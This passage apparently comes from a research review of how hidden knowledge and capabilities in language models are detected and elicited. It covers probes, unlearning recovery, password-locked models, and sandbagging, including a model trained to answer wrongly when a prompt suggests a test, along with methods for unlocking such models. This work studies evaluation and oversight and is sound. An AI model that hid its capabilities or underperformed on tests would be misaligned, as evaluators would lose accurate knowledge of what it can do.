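Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made a fairer comparison by applying one definition of knowledge to both the probe and the model's outputs. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and measured how often a score ranked the correct answer higher:

*K* = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs

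For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, mostly versions of "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. Gemma was more likely to write the correct answer than the incorrect one in three of the eight possible pairs, so *K* was 0.375. Asking Gemma whether each answer was correct gave a *K* of 0.625, and a probe gave 1.

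The full study used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, each paired with one correct and one incorrect answer. The probe therefore had to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, and could not succeed just by detecting which questions the model could answer.

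The probe gave a higher *K* than any of the three scores based on the models' outputs, for every model and type of question. On average, its *K* was 40 per cent higher than the best of theirs (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

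That last result is unlikely to be luck, because there were usually many incorrect candidates. However, the probe may have favored the added answers because they were real names from a database, while some of the models' incorrect answers may have been invented. Researchers could check this by adding a name that correctly answers a different question of the same type. If the probe often ranked that name first too, it would be detecting real names rather than the answer to the question.

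The probe also worked on activations recorded after the model had read the candidate answer, so it shows that the model can recognise an answer, but not that the answer was present in its activity while it was trying to produce one. People can often recognise a name they cannot recall, and explaining this does not require a second memory store. Some of the knowledge was also available from the models' outputs, since asking them whether an answer was correct always gave a higher *K* than using the probability that they would write it. Training the models to judge answers on the same 2,000 questions would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the probe's training.

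### Stored facts and failures of recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for unexpressed knowledge without using probes, so they could include models whose weights are not public. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could supply the fact after reading the passage that led up to it in the source text. It counted as knowing the fact if it could answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. A direct question might ask where the band Oasis first performed, and a reverse question might ask which band first performed at that club.

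By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without step-by-step reasoning. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may be knowledge a model can recall only in the right context.

But the definitions exaggerate the gap. A model counted as having stored a fact if it passed either of two tests, but it counted as knowing the fact only if it answered all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each test or question right, it would seem to have stored 99 per cent of the facts and to know only 66 per cent, even though the tests and questions were equally hard.

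Comparing direct and reverse questions avoids this problem, because there were two questions of each kind. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of its stored facts when asked directly and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. But across the 13 models, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the answer appeared in a list of options. The models had apparently learned the connection in both directions but were worse at producing the answer in reverse.

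Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that reasoning models had failed to recall. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined why in *Thinking to Recall*. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on another. Many repetitions helped more than one, so the extra computation seems to matter. Giving the model a short list of related facts that it had recalled while reasoning produced most of the benefit of full reasoning. Like the prosopagnosic patients who recognise an actor among other actors, the model could produce some answers once it had more help.

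### When a model knows something and does not say it

If the probe and the answers depend on the same weak signal, the probe's greater sensitivity is enough to explain the gap between them. The model should then answer more accurately on questions where the probe is more confident, and anything that strengthens the signal should improve both the probe's accuracy and the model's. The grammar results fit this explanation. The factual results also show that a model can recognise some answers it almost never produces, but explaining this doesn't require a separate store of knowledge.

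The claim that a model knows something it does not say is more convincing when its answers contradict that knowledge. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, Gemma was right about 40 per cent of the time when told to answer incorrectly. Guessing between "true" and "false" would give about 50 per cent if the statements were evenly balanced. Scoring reliably below chance requires some information about which answer is correct. If a model also judges the same statements correctly when told to be honest, ignorance cannot explain its wrong answers.

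Without such a reversal, researchers need to find the correct answer in the model's activity before anyone supplies it, using a probe that passes the right controls. They also need to show that this information can affect what the model writes. Strengthening it should make the model correctly answer questions it previously got wrong, while an equally large change in a random direction should not.

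## Elicitation: what a model can be brought to do

The most direct way to show that a model has an ability missing from its ordinary answers is to get the model to use it. This is called elicitation, and its methods include better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training. Rewording the question, as in a reformatting probe, takes the least effort. But when a method works, it may have revealed an ability the model already had or supplied one it lacked. To tell which, we need to know what it means for a model to have an ability.

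### What it means to have a capability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does well on a representative set of questions. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do well on them, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not supply the ability. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. If a model possesses a capability without exhibiting it, people who do not know a prompt that works will not see the capability.

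Philosophers have tried to define what a model can do more precisely by adapting an old analysis of human ability, on which people can do something if they would succeed if they tried. In the version for language models, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds whenever it tries under some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of choosing tokens. A model counts as trying to multiply two numbers if multiplication best explains its output, which doesn't imply that it has an intention. One check is whether the output changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer every question with 84 and then asks for 12 times 7. The answer is correct, but the model would also answer 84 if asked for 12 times 8, so it was not trying to multiply.

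On this analysis, a refusal is not an inability, because training a model to refuse certain requests changes how often it tries and may not change how often it succeeds when it tries. The analysis works less well for a model that never tries under any conditions. It may be true that such a model would succeed if it tried, but nobody could ever get it to do the task. One fix is to also require that the model have a realistic chance of producing output that counts as doing the task.

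*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an alternative that does not mention trying, in which a model can add if it contains any circuit that performs addition, whether or not that circuit is ever active. This would count an ability the model never uses as a capability, which may suit someone studying the model's structure but not someone who wants to know what the model could do in practice.

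"Reliably" also needs explaining. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) points out that a single pass rate can combine tasks a model cannot do with tasks it does only on some attempts. Occasional success may be enough for someone who can check several answers and keep a correct one, but not for someone who gets one answer and uses it.

### Why a capability claim needs a budget

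Suppose a model fails most of a set of geometry problems but succeeds when the prompt includes a hint about which extra line to draw. We can fairly say that the model can finish the solution once someone has told it which line to draw, but finding that line is often the hardest part of a geometry problem. The conditional analysis seems to imply that the model can solve the whole problem, because a prompt is one of the background conditions. Giving the model a misleading hint would help show whether it can also judge if a line is useful.

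If the model instead succeeds only with a program that does algebra, the verdict depends on whether we count the program as part of the model. The two together can solve the problems, and the model by itself can work out what the program needs to compute. Someone evaluating a product that always includes the program can reasonably treat both as one system.

Putting ten worked examples in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the examples are another background condition. Training on the same ten examples changes the weights and, strictly speaking, produces a different model, whose success is only indirect evidence about the original. That evidence can still be strong, because ten examples are very unlikely to teach a model geometry, though they may teach it to write out full solutions instead of guessing.

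A model could learn a lot of geometry from ten thousand training examples. If it succeeds only after that much training, this shows that it can acquire the ability, but not that it already had it.

The conditional analysis gives no cutoff between ten examples and ten thousand. A claim about a capability should therefore include its elicitation budget: the prompts, tools, attempts, examples and training used to obtain the result. For example, a researcher might report that a model solves 80 per cent of the problems within ten attempts, with an algebra program and no extra training.

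The number of attempts can matter a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, the chance of success on one attempt, from capability, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. That is useful only if someone can recognise the correct answer.

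Whether a model fails at a problem also depends on how many attempts it gets. If it fails 128 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore sorts problems into those that are practically impossible for a model, those it can reliably solve, and those in between, where success is possible but uncertain.

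How much elicitation a test should include depends on its purpose. People who can use a model only through a website can change their prompts but not its weights. If the weights can be downloaded, users can also train the model, so a safety test should include training.

### Savings in relearning

Psychologists met a similar problem when they studied memories that people could not recall. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus measured such memories by the time they saved when he learned the same material again. If learning a list took time *L* and relearning it took time *R*, then:

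savings = (*L* − *R*) / *L*

A list that takes 20 minutes to learn and 8 minutes to relearn a month later gives savings of 60 per cent, even if the person could not recall any of it before relearning. Tests in which people with prosopagnosia relearn names for faces they used to know rely on the same reasoning. Murre and Chessa (2022) prove in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* that savings do not depend on how strongly a person first encoded the material or how long they spent learning it.

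*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* notes that the measurement itself consists of relearning the material. A psychologist therefore cannot test the same memory again in its original state. A language model researcher can avoid this problem by saving a copy of the model before the training.

The number of training examples helps to show whether training revealed an ability or taught it. A single solved problem cannot teach a model to program, so a large improvement after one example must come mostly from abilities the model already had.

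Researchers can also compare the model's learning speed with that of a control model that never had the ability. The control should otherwise be as similar as possible. A model that knows Spanish will probably learn French faster than an untrained one, even if it has never seen French. Fast learning therefore shows savings for French only if a control with the same knowledge of Spanish learns more slowly.

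The remaining evidence is transfer to items not included in the training. In a psychology experiment, people learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard, partly forgot them, and then relearned some of them. Their memory for the other positions improved too. *Free-Lunch Learning* proves that in certain networks this effect follows from storing many associations in the same weights, and that it becomes more likely as the number of weights grows.

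In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) found that relearning some associations made the others worse in networks that had forgotten because their weights shrank towards zero. So if relearning some associations does not improve the others, that does not prove the others are gone.

Transfer can also make a newly taught skill look like one the model already had. Relearning one person's birthday gives no information about another's, so improvement on birthdays outside the training set suggests that the model already had them. But practising some algebra problems can teach methods that work on others, so for skills like algebra researchers have to rely more on the number of training examples and the comparison with a control.

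### When suppression becomes loss

Training can stop a model from using an ability long before it destroys the ability. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French passages and then continued with English alone. The model almost stopped writing French well before the hundredth step of the new training, but its activations still differed between sensible and scrambled French sentences until after that step. If the researchers put French back into the training while this difference remained, the model recovered its French immediately. If they waited until the difference was gone, it relearned French much less well. Results were similar with English and Turkish.

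Luo and colleagues also used an artificial grammar to study why the two changes happen at such different speeds. They trained models on the full grammar and then on sentences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules, but could still interpret them in a given text for orders of magnitude longer. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, doubled the time the models took to stop using the rules and quadrupled the time they took to lose the ability to interpret them. This is what one would expect if a steady push causes the suppression and accumulated random changes cause the eventual loss.

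The experiment removed material from the training and added nothing new, so other kinds of training may give different results. It does show that the same model can pass a relearning test at one stage and fail it at a later one, while its ordinary output stays almost the same.

### Models trained to conceal a skill

An elicitation method is hard to judge on an ordinary model because nobody knows the model's true ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building password-locked models, which they trained to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover, so a method can be judged by whether it reaches that score without the password.

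The main experiments used models with 7 billion weights and four tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining errors in programs, and answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects. For the three tasks that required longer answers, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information.

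The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When a weaker model that often made mistakes supplied the examples, the password-locked models ended up better than the weaker model but worse than they were with the password, however many examples they saw. This is a problem for testing very capable models, because people may be unable to write examples as good as the model's best work.

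Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers and needs no examples. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a weak model that rarely answered correctly, so there were few correct answers to reward. A model that produced random tokens did not improve.

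These locks may have been easy to undo because Greenblatt and colleagues added them at the end of training. To test this, they trained much smaller models on a toy task with the lock present from the beginning. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but the amount was still small. The researchers warn that abilities hidden in other ways may be harder to find, partly because they had trained their models to be especially good at the hidden tasks.

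*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several elicitation methods. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that, in that comparison, prompting and further training could recover hidden abilities, but adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations could not. On programming, only further training worked.

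Le and colleagues disputed the result for activations. Their method, grafting, sets the activity along a direction to the value it has when the model answers honestly, instead of adding a fixed amount. They tested it on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, using multiple-choice science questions, and measured how much of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores each method recovered. If a model scores 20 per cent when locked, 90 when unlocked and 83 after elicitation, the method has recovered 63 of 70 points, or 90 per cent.

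| Method | Share of the gap recovered, range over eleven models |
|---|---|
| Grafting | 94–101% |
| Further training | 90–103% |
| Setting the direction to zero | 6–101% |
| Adding random noise | 0–3% |
| Changing a random direction | 0–1% |

Setting the activity to zero gave varied results because the locks worked like switches with a threshold. In one model, the activity along the direction was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. The score stayed low until the activity had moved about 61 per cent of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one. Zero is 29 per cent of the way, so setting the activity to zero usually left the lock in place.

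Grafting also recovered 92 to 105 per cent of the gap in three models locked on programming. In a general-purpose model it recovered only 39 per cent, and the model became worse at programming when given the password. Among the password-locked models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, grafting recovered 94 and 99 per cent of the gap in two, but only 44 per cent in another.

However, Le and colleagues had an advantage in the main tests over an evaluator who does not know the password, because they learned the honest value by recording the models' activations with the password present. They needed only a few such recordings, and those could come from a different subject, but without any, the method recovered only about 28 per cent of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026)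 also objects to using the password, since anyone who knows it does not need elicitation. Grafting is therefore better evidence about how these locks work than about how easily an outsider could discover them.

Some models resisted every method. Hofstätter and colleagues had added a defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model's internal activity, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is absent. On Le and colleagues' version of such a model, grafting lowered the score slightly and further training recovered no more than 19 per cent of the gap. With the password, the model was almost as accurate as before. All these methods could fail on a real model with the same defence, and an evaluator would have no password to show that the ability was still there.

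The result also depends on how researchers score the answers. On a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues, grafting seemed to recover 89 per cent of the gap when only the chosen letter counted, but the figure fell to 35 per cent when the model also had to write coherent text.

### Whether "unlearned" facts are gone

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning. If the model then scores low on tests of that knowledge, the knowledge may be gone, or the model may only have stopped using it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test based on transfer to distinguish these two cases.

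"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" applied unlearning to a set of facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The facts were chosen to be as independent as possible, so that learning some would not help the model guess others. If the model then answered correctly on the remaining facts, they must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

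Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, using three unlearning methods. One lowered the probability the model assigned to the facts, another disturbed its activations when it processed text about them, and the third trained it on wrong answers. They calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's score after retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining. For facts from the models' original training, the rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge, so the methods had suppressed most of the information rather than removed it.

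The recovery rate makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, because a model can get some multiple-choice answers right by guessing. If the original model scores 70 per cent and guessing would score 25 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means a score of about 62 per cent. At that score, the model has recovered 81 per cent of the original model's advantage over guessing.

Deeb and Roger also used invented people with random birthdays, which the models could not have known beforehand. After retraining on four-fifths of the birthdays, a model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2 per cent on the rest, so the retraining taught it little about those. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods gave recovery rates below 35 per cent. If the original model scored close to 100 per cent, this is about what a model that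 had never learned the birthdays would achieve.

Facts learned in a short final stage of training may thus be easier to remove than facts from the main training. The test may also have missed some birthdays that were still stored in the model. If training hides each fact separately, relearning some facts may not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger created this harder case by teaching a model birthdays and then training only its later layers to hide some but not others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent, but retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 83 per cent.

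Other studies recovered "unlearned" knowledge without retraining on any of it. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that simply rewording the prompt or adding five examples to it could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data almost completely restored the original performance. Unrelated data could not have taught the model the missing facts, so this recovery is strong evidence that the facts were still in the weights.

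The choice of training data can determine whether a model recovers unlearned material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless sentences on the same topic sometimes failed to restore the material even after many steps, while harmless sentences with a similar structure restored it after a few. In those cases, a researcher who had tried only the same-topic sentences would have wrongly concluded that the material was gone.

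*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) shows why relearning speed needs the right control. After researchers edited a secret out of a model, training on the secret itself brought it back within one to three steps, while the unedited model needed two. A secret that short might be quick to learn from scratch, so the most useful comparison would be with a similar model that had never seen it. Training on related text that didn't contain the secret did not bring it back. An activation probe still detected the secret perfectly, which is better evidence that it had survived than the relearning speed.

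### Four reasons for a low score

A low score can mean that the ability is absent, that the format obscures it, that the model is holding back, or that an outside filter is blocking it. Each predicts something different:

| Reason | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| The ability is absent | Training helps no more than it helps a similar model known to lack the ability |
| The format obscures it | The score rises in another fair format |
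| The model holds back | A few good examples, or removing whatever triggers the behaviour, produces a large rise |
| A filter blocks it | The score rises when the developer turns the filter off, with the same weights and prompts |

These reasons can occur together, and some of their signs overlap. A few training examples may help because they stop a model from holding back or show it the right format. To distinguish these two explanations, a researcher could first check whether the model answers easy questions correctly in the same format.

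Deliberate underperformance is often called sandbagging. It is easiest to detect when a model scores well below chance, since ignorance cannot explain that. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model answer incorrectly whenever the prompt suggested a test. It got 85 per cent of multiple-choice questions right without the suggestion and 4 per cent with it. Guessing would give about 25 per cent. A model that imitates a weaker one, like those of Greenblatt and colleagues, lacks this warning sign. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it than in ordinary use, so even a good explanation of a test score may not apply outside the test.

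Filters differ from the other causes because they are outside the model. Many commercial products use separate programs to check requests and answers. An evaluator can count blocked answers separately if the product reports them, but if a filter changes a request or reply without telling the user, the result may look like an ordinary mistake. When a different prompt gets a better answer, an outside evaluator cannot always tell whether it helped the model or only avoided the filter. The developer can resolve this by running the same questions without the filter or by disclosing which answers it affected.

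A product with a perfect filter would lack a capability that the model inside it still had, but only the model's capabilities would matter to someone who obtained the weights.

### Separate locks and separate capabilities

A successful elicitation can show that a capability is present, but not that it is separate from another one. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some models with a different password for each subject. Suppose one of these models scores 70 per cent on biology and 30 on law with the biology password, and the reverse with the law password. Because the scores cross over, no single shared resource can explain them. But the passwords control access to each subject separately, and the model might still use exactly the same components to answer both kinds of question.

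Unlocking two abilities together is no better evidence that they share components. In the same study, training on examples from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when they had different passwords. Le and colleagues found that a direction learned from school science questions also unlocked answers about hazardous biology. That direction seems to represent that the model is withholding an answer, whatever the subject. It did not unlock models that withheld answers for another reason, such as an instruction in the prompt.

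If training after an ablation restores a lost ability, the model may be performing the task in a different way, as happens when backup components compensate for damage. The recovery shows that the damaged model can learn or relearn the task, but not that the ablated component was unimportant in the intact model.

Elicitation can still make a test for separate capabilities fairer by raising scores that are too low to show damage. Researchers should find conditions in which the model does well on both tasks, and keep those conditions the same while they disable parts of the model.
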